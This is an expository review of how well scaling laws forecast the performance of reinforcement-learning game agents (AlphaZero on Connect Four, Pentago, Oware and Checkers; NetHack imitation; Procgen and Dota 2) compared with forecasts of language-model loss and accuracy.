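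## AlphaZero on Connect Four, Pentago and other games

Jones extrapolated from small boards to larger ones. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, kept the game fixed and varied the size of the agent's neural network, as the vision studies had done. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players try to line up four disks by dropping them into seven columns, so they have at most 7 possible moves per turn. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board and rotate one quarter of the board after placing each marble, which gives them up to 288 possible moves per turn.

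The networks had plain, fully connected layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide. Neumann and Gros trained each version six times from different random starts and left almost every setting at its default. They calculated Elo ratings from matches within a pool of 1,326 Connect Four agents and another of 714 Pentago agents.

### From Elo to Bradley-Terry strength

The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength $\gamma$, and player A's expected score against player B is

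$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

where a draw counts as half a win. Elo is the same model on a logarithmic scale, with a rating of $R = 400\log_{10}\gamma$. If ratings rise by $c$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, then $R = c\log_{10}C$ plus a constant, and strength follows a power law:

$$\gamma \propto C^{\,c/400}$$

In both games, the slope was about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, which makes the exponent 220/400, or 0.55:

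| Compute (first agent = 1) | Elo above the first agent | Strength | Expected score against the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 220 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 440 | 12.6 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 660 | 44.7 | 98% |

Strength grows by the same factor at every step, but the expected score against a fixed opponent soon nears its maximum. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about chess, where engines have long been able to beat any human, so further gains in strength hardly change their results against humans.

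### Exponents for size and compute

Neumann and Gros measured how playing strength grows with the number of parameters $N$ when training is long enough not to limit it, and with compute along the compute frontier. They also measured how the best network size grows with compute. An appendix repeats the analysis for Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits and capture them.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
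|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against parameters, $\alpha_N$ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against compute, $\alpha_C$ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best size against compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Connect Four and Pentago have nearly identical exponents, even though they differ greatly in the number of moves available. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games may share exponents. Oware doesn't fit this pattern, but its agents needed longer training, and its $\alpha_N$ was still rising when the runs ended. Hex doesn't fit either. Jones's slope of 510 Elo corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, so doubling compute gives an expected score of 71% in Hex but only 59% in Connect Four. The difference could come from the game itself or from the networks, because Jones increased depth as well as width. Either way, forecasting results for a new game would require measuring its slope first.

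The third exponent follows from the other two. A fully trained network of size $N$ has strength proportional to $N^{\alpha_N}$, and an agent on the compute frontier has strength proportional to $C^{\alpha_C}$. Setting the two proportional to each other gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,\alpha_C/\alpha_N}$$

For Connect Four, the best network size grows as compute raised to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 4.2 times larger and trains for about 2.4 times as many steps.

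This derivation holds only if agents on the frontier fall short of their full strength by the same number of Elo points at every size. They fall short because they are not fully trained, and they keep improving well past the point where they were the best use of their compute. The condition seems to have been roughly true, because the calculated exponent closely matched the sizes of the agents on the frontier when only the height of the line was fitted. The match shows that the three laws are consistent with one another over the range of the experiments. It is little evidence about larger agents, because the exponent and the agent sizes it was compared with came from the same experiments.

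### The missing test on larger agents

Neumann and Gros left their largest agents out of the fits, but this was not a held-out test. In Connect Four, the excluded agents were within 10 Elo of a program that plays perfectly, so they could not have stayed on any rising line. In Pentago, the largest agents were close to a benchmark player that combined a much longer search with a 4-terabyte database of perfect moves. Zheng and colleagues list this study and Jones's among those that did not validate their predictions, and for this study the criticism seems right. Anyone could run a useful test on the public data by fitting the line to the smallest networks and predicting the middle-sized ones, which still have room to improve.

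The ratings are better supported than those for Hex. Ratings from a closed pool can mislead if all the agents play in similar ways. To check this, Neumann and Gros weakened the perfect Connect Four program to varying degrees by adding randomness to its moves. They then rated the agents again without using any games between two AlphaZero agents. The exponent for network size hardly changed.

Elo also changed more regularly with network size than loss did. When Neumann and Gros tested the Connect Four agents on positions with known outcomes, the error in the networks' value estimates barely changed with size, and it rose again for the largest networks. Someone forecasting from those errors alone would have concluded that larger networks were no better. This may be because the positions came from games of random moves, which look quite different from the games the agents learned from. The 2024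 follow-up used positions from the agents' own training games, and on those the larger networks were clearly more accurate.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros extrapolated their scaling law to two DeepMind systems: AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They plotted each system's network size against its training compute, using other researchers' estimates of the compute. Both networks were far smaller than the law's optimal size for that compute. If the law applies to them, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to 100 times larger.

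Extrapolating the Connect Four scaling law to a network 100 times the size of AlphaZero's goes far beyond the networks used to fit it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of AlphaZero's networks as 27.6 million parameters. The largest Connect Four network had about 230,000, calculated from its layer widths. The extrapolated network would have nearly 3 billion parameters, about 12,000 times as many as the largest network in the fit. By the law's exponent, that corresponds to almost 4 million times as much compute.

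The comparison also assumes that the line has the same slope and height for Go and chess as for Connect Four. The assumption about slope may not hold, since Oware has an exponent of 0.49. With that exponent, the two DeepMind networks still come out too small, but by much less.

The height of the line may be a bigger problem. In a fully connected network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication per position. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every point of the board, so each parameter in a filter takes part in about 361 multiplications on a Go board and 64 on a chessboard. A convolutional network therefore needs far more computation per position than a fully connected one with the same number of parameters. Since compute is measured in operations, operations per position would be a fairer measure of size than parameter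 count. Measuring size this way would move the DeepMind networks up by roughly the amount they appear to fall short of the line. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that the type of network could matter, as could the larger boards and different rules, and leave the question to future work.

They offer one piece of independent evidence that the networks in both systems were too small for their compute budgets. The published training curves for both systems have long tails in which the agents barely improved, whereas the agents on the frontier in Connect Four and Pentago were still improving quickly. The long tails could also have other causes, such as the schedule for lowering the learning rate.

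None of this tests a forecast of playing strength, because no one trained the recommended network to see whether it would win. The graph only compares a network's size with a recommended size, and it doesn't show how many Elo points DeepMind supposedly lost. Even if a larger network would have been stronger with the same search, it might not have won more games, because it would have examined fewer positions in the time allowed for a move. Neumann and Gros tested this with fully trained Connect Four agents, giving each the same amount of computation per move. Strength rose with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend, and this happened at smaller sizes when the agents had less computation per move.

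### A possible cause in the frequency of positions

Extrapolating a scaling law would be safer if its cause were known. Neumann and Gros's 2024 follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looks for the cause in how often each board position occurs. Zipf's law, best known from word counts, states that the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

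Board games produce this pattern even without skilled players. Suppose each player picks at random from seven moves and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After one move there are 7 positions, each reached in one game in 7, and after two moves there are 49, each reached in one game in 49. A position's frequency is inversely proportional to the number of positions at that stage, which gives an exponent of about 1. In the agents' training games, the exponent was between about 0.8 and 1.0 for both Connect Four and Pentago.

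The link to scaling comes from a theory of language models that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. They assume that a model learns separate skills in order of frequency and that each skill takes up a fixed share of the network. A network that has room for $n$ skills then fails on all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}$$

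A power law in frequency therefore becomes a power law in loss. But this holds only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and for board positions it is mostly below 1, so the theory can't be applied to the games simply by treating each position as a skill. It also does not produce the measured exponent of 0.88. Neumann and Gros agree that positions are only a proxy for skills, and that a theory connecting position frequencies to Elo is still missing.

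Neumann and Gros tested the idea in two ways. The first was to vary temperature, a setting that controls how often an agent plays a move other than the one its search prefers. Lowering it makes games repeat more often, which changes the frequency curve. As the temperature varied, the frequency exponent and the exponent for network size changed together. Neumann and Gros confirmed with the perfect Connect Four program that the agents' choice of moves was no worse anywhere in the range they used, and concluded that the frequencies had caused the change in scaling. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because they changed the temperature only in games played after training. The networks had therefore learned the same things each time, but the theory is about what networks learn. The relationship between the two exponents was also curved, whereas the theory predicts a straight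 line.

The second test is more convincing. Agents estimated the outcomes of common positions more accurately than those of rare ones, even though the rare positions are easier. Rare positions tend to come late in the game, when few moves remain, and conventional programs solve them much faster than common ones. Frequency therefore seems to affect what a network learns more than difficulty does. However, accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory assumes a sharp cutoff between learned and unlearned skills.

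### Larger agents that played worse

In an earlier paper, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neumann and Gros reported that Elo rose with the logarithm of network size in Oware as well as in Connect Four and Pentago. They proposed a general formula in which the expected match result depends only on the ratio of the two networks' sizes. With the Oware exponent of 0.75, a network ten times larger than its opponent should score 85%.

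The formula failed for the largest Oware agents, which were weaker than medium-sized ones. The follow-up found the same reversal in Checkers. In both games, ratings rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the fall.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* points out that Connect Four and Pentago boards fill up during play, so the number of possible positions keeps growing, while captures empty the board in Oware and Checkers. Many Oware and Checkers games therefore pass through the same few endings, which makes some endings among the most common positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two opposing kings on a Checkers board. In Oware, the roughly 160 most common positions are all openings, but more than 80% of the positions ranked below them are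 endings.

In the proposed mechanism, a small network has room for little more than the openings, while a large one also learns many endings. As the agents improve, the correct values of the openings change, because a position that leads to a draw between beginners may be a win between experts. The values of the endings stay almost the same. Both networks then have to relearn the openings. The small one does so, since it has little else to learn. The large one already predicts most positions well, and if the changing targets have put some of its neurons out of use, it can relearn the openings only by forgetting some of the endings. Training can get stuck there, leaving the agent with accurate knowledge of endings, which the search could have worked out anyway, and poor knowledge of openings, where it needs the network most.

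Measurements of the Oware networks support part of this account. Larger networks were more accurate on endings and less accurate on openings. As the largest network trained, its error on openings fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on endings fell throughout. The idea that neurons go out of use is an assumption taken from other research. Removing the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem, which suggests that the split between openings and endings explains at most part of it.

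Neumann and Gros had offered a different explanation in 2022. Their Oware networks received the number of seeds in each pit as an integer, while the Connect Four and Pentago networks received only zeros and ones. Large networks had also failed on a toy problem with non-binary inputs, but they recovered when a new version of the agent had to beat the old one before replacing it. AlphaGo Zero used this safeguard, but the software for the board-game experiments did not. If the safeguard also worked in Oware, the reversal would be due to a flaw in one version of AlphaZero that other versions could avoid.

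Whichever explanation is right, the small agents' ratings followed a straight line up to the reversal, so a better fit or a more flexible formula would not have predicted it. The compute frontier for Oware also stayed straight, because the large networks that failed were never on it. Extrapolating that frontier would have missed the problem until the compute budget required a network larger than the size where the reversal began.

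If the frequency explanation is right, researchers could check for the risk of a reversal in advance by seeing whether endings are unusually common in games played by small agents, since the frequency curve varied little between small and large agents on the same game. By this test, Go and chess should be safer than Checkers, because a Go board is nearly full at the end and checkmate can happen with many pieces left. But the evidence comes from only four games, two with both unusually common endings and the reversal, and two with neither. If the two features were unrelated, they would still match this way by chance one time in six.

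### Chess transformers without search

No study of chess or Go from 2024 to 2026 appears to have published a scaling forecast and then compared it with a larger agent. The closest available test uses three chess transformers that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The models choose moves without looking ahead. Two later studies rated the same models in new tournaments, so we can draw a line through the two smaller models' ratings against the logarithm of parameter count and compare it with the largest model's rating.

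The later ratings come from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, and from *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess model that follows instructions about playing style:

| Ratings from | 9 million parameters | 136 million | 270 million | Predicted gain, 136 to 270 million | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | 2025 | 2259 | 2299 | 59 | 40 |
| Monroe and colleagues | 2044 | 2257 | 2299 | 54 | 42 |
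| *CHSM8* | 2321 | 2431 | 2418 | 28 | −13 |

The largest model falls below the line all three times, but each rating has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 40 points, which is too wide to test the small gains from doubling the parameters. The gap between the smallest and largest models also ranges from 97 to 274 points depending on the tournament, so the slope of the line depends on which other players are in the tournament.

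Network design made more difference than the last doubling in size. Monroe and colleagues built a transformer whose attention mechanism adapts to the geometry of the chessboard. With 191 million parameters, it was rated 75 points above the 270-million-parameter model and used about a fiftieth of the computation per move.

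## Agents in single-player and video games

Elo suits board games because every game has a result. In most video games an agent earns points instead, and its mean return, the average number of points per playthrough, may not follow a simple curve as compute grows. For example, in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with extremely rare rewards, mean return can stay at zero while the agent learns a good deal.

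Return can also rise suddenly as agents improve. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) give the example of StarPilot in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. This shooting game awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little extra skill to average 15 or 20. A curve fitted to the weaker agents would not predict this rapid rise.

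In CoinRun, the agent gets 10 points if it reaches a coin and nothing otherwise, so improving from 90% success to 99% adds only 0.9 points despite removing nine tenths of the failures. Hilton and colleagues found that the odds of failure, $F = (10-R)/R$, where $R$ is the mean return, were a better measure for this game. These odds fell roughly as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.40 in one difficulty mode and 0.48 in the other, so doubling compute cut them by about a quarter. This resembles Elo in board games, where the odds of winning follow a power law.

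### Intrinsic performance

Most games lack such a convenient measure, so Hilton and colleagues defined one that works for any game. They start with a family of networks that differ in size but are trained in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the minimum compute needed to train a network in the family to the same score. If that minimum is $10^{17}$ operations for an average of 15 points, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of $10^{17}$, however much compute its own training used.

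On this scale, the compute frontier is a straight line by definition, so its straightness is not evidence of anything. The empirical claim concerns agents that are off the frontier as well as on it:

$$I^{-\beta} = A N^{-\alpha_N} + B E^{-\alpha_E}$$

Here $I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the number of interactions, or steps the agent takes in the game. $A$, $B$ and the exponents are constants. The first term is the limit set by the network's size, and the second is the limit set by the length of training. Compute is measured as $N \times E$, and $I$ must equal compute on the frontier, so the other two exponents determine $\beta$ through $1/\beta = 1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_E$.

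Measuring the frontier directly would take many runs, so Hilton and colleagues instead fitted the constants together with a conversion from score to intrinsic performance. The conversion can take any shape that never falls as the score rises, but it must be the same for every network size. A single conversion might not work for every size, so a good fit is informative.

The formula fitted well in three Procgen games (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot) and in a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, once the earliest part of training was excluded. The best network size grew in proportion to compute raised to a power of 0.40 to 0.65 in the main Procgen experiments and about 0.76 in Dota 2.

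The published constants for StarPilot's hard mode show what the rescaling does. These are the formula's values for three networks after 200 million interactions:

| Parameters | Compute used ($N \times E$) | Intrinsic performance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,400 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹² | 27% |
| 1.24 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 99% |
| 9.94 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 56% |

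The middle network is almost exactly the right size for the amount of training it received. For their sizes, the smallest network trained for too long and the largest too briefly. A smaller network trained for longer could have matched the largest one's score with a little over half the compute.

### Why a measure built from compute can still fail

The formula can predict how quickly a new network will reach a score that an agent has already reached. Hilton and colleagues calculate that in StarPilot, an infinitely wide network would match their largest one after about half as many interactions.

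Intrinsic performance can't be used to forecast a higher score than any in the data. If a researcher plans a run with ten times the compute, the agent's intrinsic performance should be about ten times higher, but this only restates the increase in compute. Converting it to points requires the conversion curve, which ends at the best score so far. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that forecasting beyond the data requires a measure such as CoinRun's odds of failure.

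When the formula does make a forecast, it can be wrong. In a toy game where agents earned rewards for naming handwritten digits, the exponent for interactions was noticeably lower in early and middle training than in late training. A fit to only the earlier data would have predicted slower progress than the agents made.

The flexible conversion also leaves the exponents loosely determined. For CoinRun's easy mode, the researchers fitted the formula once with intrinsic performance and once with the odds of failure. The first fit gave 0.54 for $\alpha_N$ and 0.46 for $\alpha_E$, and the second gave 0.90 and 1.01. The results differ partly because the second fit left out agents with high odds of failure. At 100 times the compute used for the best agent in the first fit, the recommended network has 3.7 million parameters under one set of constants and 9.5 million under the other.

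Dota 2 has a natural measure, since players compete and can be rated with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted most of the range but failed for the strongest agents, whose ratings had begun to level off. Hilton and colleagues tried two formulas with a maximum rating and were unsure whether the data justified either. The published constants give these predictions, starting from their best agent, which corresponds to about $10^{19}$ operations on the frontier:

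| Formula | Maximum TrueSkill | Gain from 100 times the compute | Gain from a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | none | 11 | 32 |
| Exponential with a maximum | 35.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Power law with a maximum | 54.0 | 6 | 14 |

The two formulas with a maximum give nearly the same rating at 100 times the compute, although their maximums are almost 19 points apart. As with ImageNet's error floor, the runs did not go far enough to locate the maximum. Each network size also had only one run.

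### Imitation learning in NetHack

An agent can also learn to copy an expert through behaviour cloning, in which a network trains on recordings of expert play to predict the expert's next action. The loss is the same kind used for language models, with actions in place of words, so researchers can compare forecasts of loss and game score for the same agents.

*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels are different every time. In the Atari games, return followed a power law in compute until the agents matched the expert, where the researchers expected the trend to end. They chose games with fairly frequent rewards and left out Montezuma's Revenge, so this result doesn't show that return scales smoothly in games in general.

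NetHack was the harder test because no agent in the fit came close to the expert, a hand-written program called AutoAscend. In an earlier version of the study, Tuyls and colleagues fitted runs of up to $10^{18}$ operations and asked what it would take to reach 10,000 points, AutoAscend's average. They worked backwards in three steps:

1. A curve relating return to loss gave the loss an agent would need.
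2. A curve relating loss to compute gave the necessary compute.
3. Two more curves gave the best network size and number of training samples for that compute.

One method of dividing the compute budget gave 43 million parameters and 144 billion samples, and a second gave 17 million parameters and 362 billion samples. At about six operations per parameter per sample, both come to $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which is 37 times the largest budget used in the fit.

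Using a preliminary fit, the researchers trained an agent with 30 million parameters on 115 billion samples. It scored 5,218 points when it always played as a human monk, which was the easier setting, and 2,740 when its characters were random. Both scores were records for a neural network trained only on recordings, but they were far below 10,000.

The agent used only 56% of the compute that the later fits called for, which explains some of the shortfall. The monk score was 52% of the target, so the missing compute could explain the whole shortfall only if return grew more than proportionally with compute. When the researchers trained NetHack agents by trial and error instead of imitation, return grew only as compute to the power 0.32. The researchers suggest that uncertainty in the exponents caused much of the error.

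The exponents for return were less certain than those for loss. The best number of samples grew as compute to the power 0.43 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.50) when the researchers judged agents by loss, and to the power 0.65 (0.48 to 0.82) when they judged them by return. Over a 37-fold extrapolation in compute, the recommended numbers of samples at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 1.7 for loss and 3.4 for return.

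The researchers also checked shorter extrapolations by fitting the six smallest compute budgets, predicting the next one, adding it to the fit and repeating. Predictions of return from compute were typically off by about 390 points, compared with about 120 for predictions from the loss an agent had reached. Loss is therefore a good guide to the score of an existing agent, but to forecast the score of an agent that hasn't been trained, a forecaster must first predict its loss.

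The final version, from December 2024, gives a better test. Tuyls and colleagues replaced the older recurrent network with a transformer, gave it information about the character's inventory, and fitted power laws with an added constant to runs of up to $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They then trained agents with 32 million, 45 million and 138 million parameters on 40 to 55 billion samples each, using about 1.5 to 9 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

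Loss matched the forecast almost perfectly. Return was slightly higher than forecast, and its error was larger than the one for loss. The fit had predicted that return would level off early, and that ceiling may have been somewhat too low. The best agent scored 7,784 points, less than half of the roughly 17,000 that AutoAscend scored in the new setup.

The larger agents also had the advantage of a gradually decreasing learning rate, which had worked better in the researchers' tests. The agents used to fit the scaling law had a constant rate. With a constant rate, the larger agents' loss would probably have been a little worse than forecast.

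Tuyls and colleagues extrapolated much further for NetHack agents that learn by trial and error. They estimated that reaching the human average of 127,000 points would take 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions by one method, or 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions by the other. Either run would take nearly five million times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and they attempted neither. Their exponent implies that an agent trained with the most compute in the fitted range would score only about 900 points.

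### World models and recordings of human play

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, trained agents to predict what a player will do and world models to predict what will happen next in a game. They used 8.6 years of recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. For the world models, a separate network turned each frame into a fixed number of tokens, and a transformer learned to predict the tokens of the next frame.

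With 256 tokens per frame, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49. To test this fit, the researchers trained a world model with 894 million parameters, using ten times as much compute as any run in the fit. They report that the result agreed very well with the predicted model size and amount of data.

The test is less demanding than it seems. A single training run passes through many levels of compute, and Pearce and colleagues compared the prediction with the point where the run came closest to the extrapolated loss curve, at about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Model size and the amount of data are also not independent checks, because compute is six times their product, so a correct prediction of one at a given compute guarantees a correct prediction of the other. The loss was worse than forecast, which the researchers attribute to limited tuning of the large run. The result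 therefore supports the forecast of how to divide compute between model size and data more strongly than the forecast of loss.

They did not run such a test for behaviour cloning, where even the fit was difficult. Cloning models that received each frame as 540 tokens were still improving when training ended if they had more than 2 million parameters. The fitted exponent for model size was 0.32, but the two best sizes they quote, 2 million parameters at $10^{18}$ operations and 11 million at $10^{19}$, imply about 0.74. A simpler design, with one embedding per frame, gave a clear frontier and an exponent of 0.66.

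Pearce and colleagues measured only loss, because testing agents in a modern video game is slow and expensive. To defend this choice, they reanalysed the results of Tuyls and colleagues and found a correlation of −0.94 or stronger between loss and return in every game they included. This correlation supports using loss to choose between agents, but it doesn't let us predict the score of an agent whose loss is lower than any yet measured, for the same reason that intrinsic performance doesn't.

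More recent work on robots also forecasts prediction error. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits several formulas to 47 checkpoints of world models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then tests the formulas on 33 checkpoints with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters. This is a proper held-out test across model sizes, but the formulas forecast the error in predicted camera features, not the robot's success at a task.

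### Forecasting the cost of a known score

Researchers can fix a target score and forecast the data and compute needed to reach it, which avoids extrapolating the score itself. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) did this for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. Their agents controlled simulated robots and did not play video games.

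These agents store their experience and can train on it repeatedly. The number of training updates per new data point, $\sigma$, sets a trade-off between data and compute. The amount of data needed to reach a score $J$ is

$$D_J = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. More updates reduce the need for new data, but never below $D_{\min}$. The compute needed is

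$$C_J = 10\,N\,B\,\sigma\,D_J$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $B$ the batch size. Raising $\sigma$ therefore saves data but eventually costs more compute. The best batch size and learning rate both fall as $\sigma$ rises, and the researchers fitted a power law to each. Keeping the settings tuned for one value of $\sigma$ gave worse results at the others.

To test their predictions, Rybkin and colleagues held out the two values of $\sigma$ that needed the most data and, separately, the two that needed the most compute. They also held out the two largest combined budgets of data and compute and predicted the best $\sigma$ for each. The predictions look good in their plots, but the researchers report no average error. The extrapolations were short, and network size stayed fixed. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) extends the method to network size and finds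 that larger networks can use larger batches.

This approach lets a researcher choose training settings for a large run without first testing them at full scale. But $D_{\min}$, $a$ and $b$ apply to only one score, and a higher score needs its own constants. The power law predicts the best $\sigma$ at larger budgets, but not how high the score will be.

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated performance itself, by one or two orders of magnitude in compute. Mean return did not extrapolate well in their single-player games, but Elo did. At 100 times the compute, they overestimated Elo by about 80 points, roughly a sixth of the gain that their fitted slopes imply. By that standard, their forecast was better than most of those for CLIP. They also used their scaling laws to guide a training run of $10^{19}$ operations, and the resulting agent set a record of 54.0% on Craftax, a difficult survival game.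 An Elo forecast would not have predicted that percentage, because a rating gives an agent's chance of outscoring another agent, not how many points it will earn.

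## How language-model loss compares

Recent forecasts of language-model loss have often missed by about half a percent, while two of the forecasts for CLIP-style models missed by more than half of the improvement they predicted. These errors are measured differently, so comparing them first requires a common scale. The remaining gap could come from the domain (language rather than images or games) or from the quantity being forecast.

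### Recent errors in loss

The loss of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to an extrapolated power law in 2020. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company says it made this forecast shortly after training began, but it published it only with the result.

More recent studies give exact errors. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million GPU-hours, to improve on the common formula with separate terms for parameters $N$ and training data $D$. That formula is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a DeepMind model. It assumes that extra data lowers the loss of small and large models by the same amount. The new formula, called Farseer, lets the effect of data depend on model size:

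$$L = U(N) + B(N)\,D^{-A(N)}$$

To estimate $A$ and $B$, the researchers compared pairs of runs with the same model size, one trained on $\sqrt2$ times as much data as the other. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels $U(N)$ and leaves only the effect of the data.

Farseer predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%. That model was about four times as large as any in the main grid of runs. Across all extrapolation targets, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, versus 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

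*Skaling* proposes a simpler change, which adds one constant, $k$, to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

On the 112 withheld high-compute runs, this formula had an average error of 0.60%, compared with 0.80% for Farseer's formula and 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula. A plain power law with a floor, fitted separately for each ratio of data to parameters, had an error of 0.99%. Even a simple formula can therefore predict language-model loss fairly well, provided the larger models keep the same ratio as the smaller ones.

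Longer extrapolations were less accurate. On seven larger runs, including models of up to 25 billion parameters, the errors were 2.3% for the Skaling formula, 2.4% for Farseer and 2.5% for Chinchilla. Farseer's error was nearly five times what its creators reported, probably in part because this fit left out the three largest model sizes in the grid and the longest runs at the other sizes, so it had to extrapolate further.

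### Half a percent of what?

A percentage error in loss looks small partly because much of the loss may never go away. "Skaling" also includes a separate set of 134 runs, for which the Chinchilla formula gives an error floor of 1.75 and the Skaling formula gives 1.14. Suppose a larger model has a loss of 2.10 and a forecast misses it by 0.5%, or about 0.011:

| Fitted floor | Loss above the floor | Miss as a share of it |
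|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.35 | 3.0% |
| 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.1% |

CLIP's ViT-g/14 had an error rate of 21.6% against a forecast of 20.9%, a miss of about 3% of the actual error rate. With the 11.1% floor from the 2025 CLIP fit, the miss was about 7% of the error above the floor. Measured this second way, it was two to six times as large as the miss in the language example, depending on which language floor is right. The language runs don't determine the floor because none of them came close to saturation. A smaller $k$ and a higher floor both flatten the curve, so a fit with a smaller $k$ and a lower floor can match the runs about as well as one with a larger $k$ and a higher floor.

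Leaving out the floor causes the same problem for language-model loss as it did for MaMMUT. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* plots language models' loss on mathematical text and reports that a fit without a floor predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

The forecast gain avoids the need to know the floor. With their rounded published constants, both formulas in "Skaling" put the largest of the 134 runs, at about $10^{21}$ operations, at a loss of roughly 2.4. For three further runs at about $10^{22}$ operations, the calculation gives:

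| | Predicted loss | Forecast gain | Average miss | Miss as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 2.19 | 0.20 | 5.2%, or 0.11 | about half |
| Skaling formula | 2.09 | 0.27 | 0.7%, or 0.015 | about 6% |

A 5% error in predicted language-model loss is therefore about as bad as the errors in the CLIP predictions, and a 0.7% error is much better than any of them.

The comparison is still unfair to CLIP in that the ViT-g/14 forecast went only 1.5 times beyond the largest fitted run. The predicted gain was therefore small, and even a slight miss was a large share of it. On the language runs, 1.5 times the compute would lower the loss by only about 0.045, so a miss of 0.5% would be about a quarter of the gain. This is still better than CLIP's 60%, but the gap is much smaller than it first appeared.

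### Loss and accuracy in the same language model

With the Delphi series, we can separate the effect of domain from the effect of metric by keeping the model fixed and changing what is forecast. Marin's *About Delphi* describes the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. Marin had forecast this model's loss to within 0.2%.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried to predict the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the accuracy of models with up to $10^{20}$ operations missed by 13 percentage points, half of the score itself. Adding models with up to $10^{22}$ operations, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the miss only to 12 points.

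The smaller models had scored close to zero, so their scores contained almost no trend to extrapolate. The researchers solved this by making the problems easier. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measured accuracy at many levels of help. With $c$ for the logarithm of compute and $H$ for the amount of help, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\left(F,\ \ell + \frac{u-\ell}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

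where $F$, $\ell$ and $u$ set the flat stretches at the bottom and top. More help has much the same effect as more compute, so small models with help reveal the part of the curve that they could not reach alone. Setting $H$ to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model without help. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ operations, this method came within 3 points of the 25.9%, a thousandfold extrapolation. The result was already known, so this was a held-out test. The help also requires worked solutions, which don't exist for every task.

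Many other language tasks are hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related accuracy to loss. Accuracy improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. One test of common-sense questions gave a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

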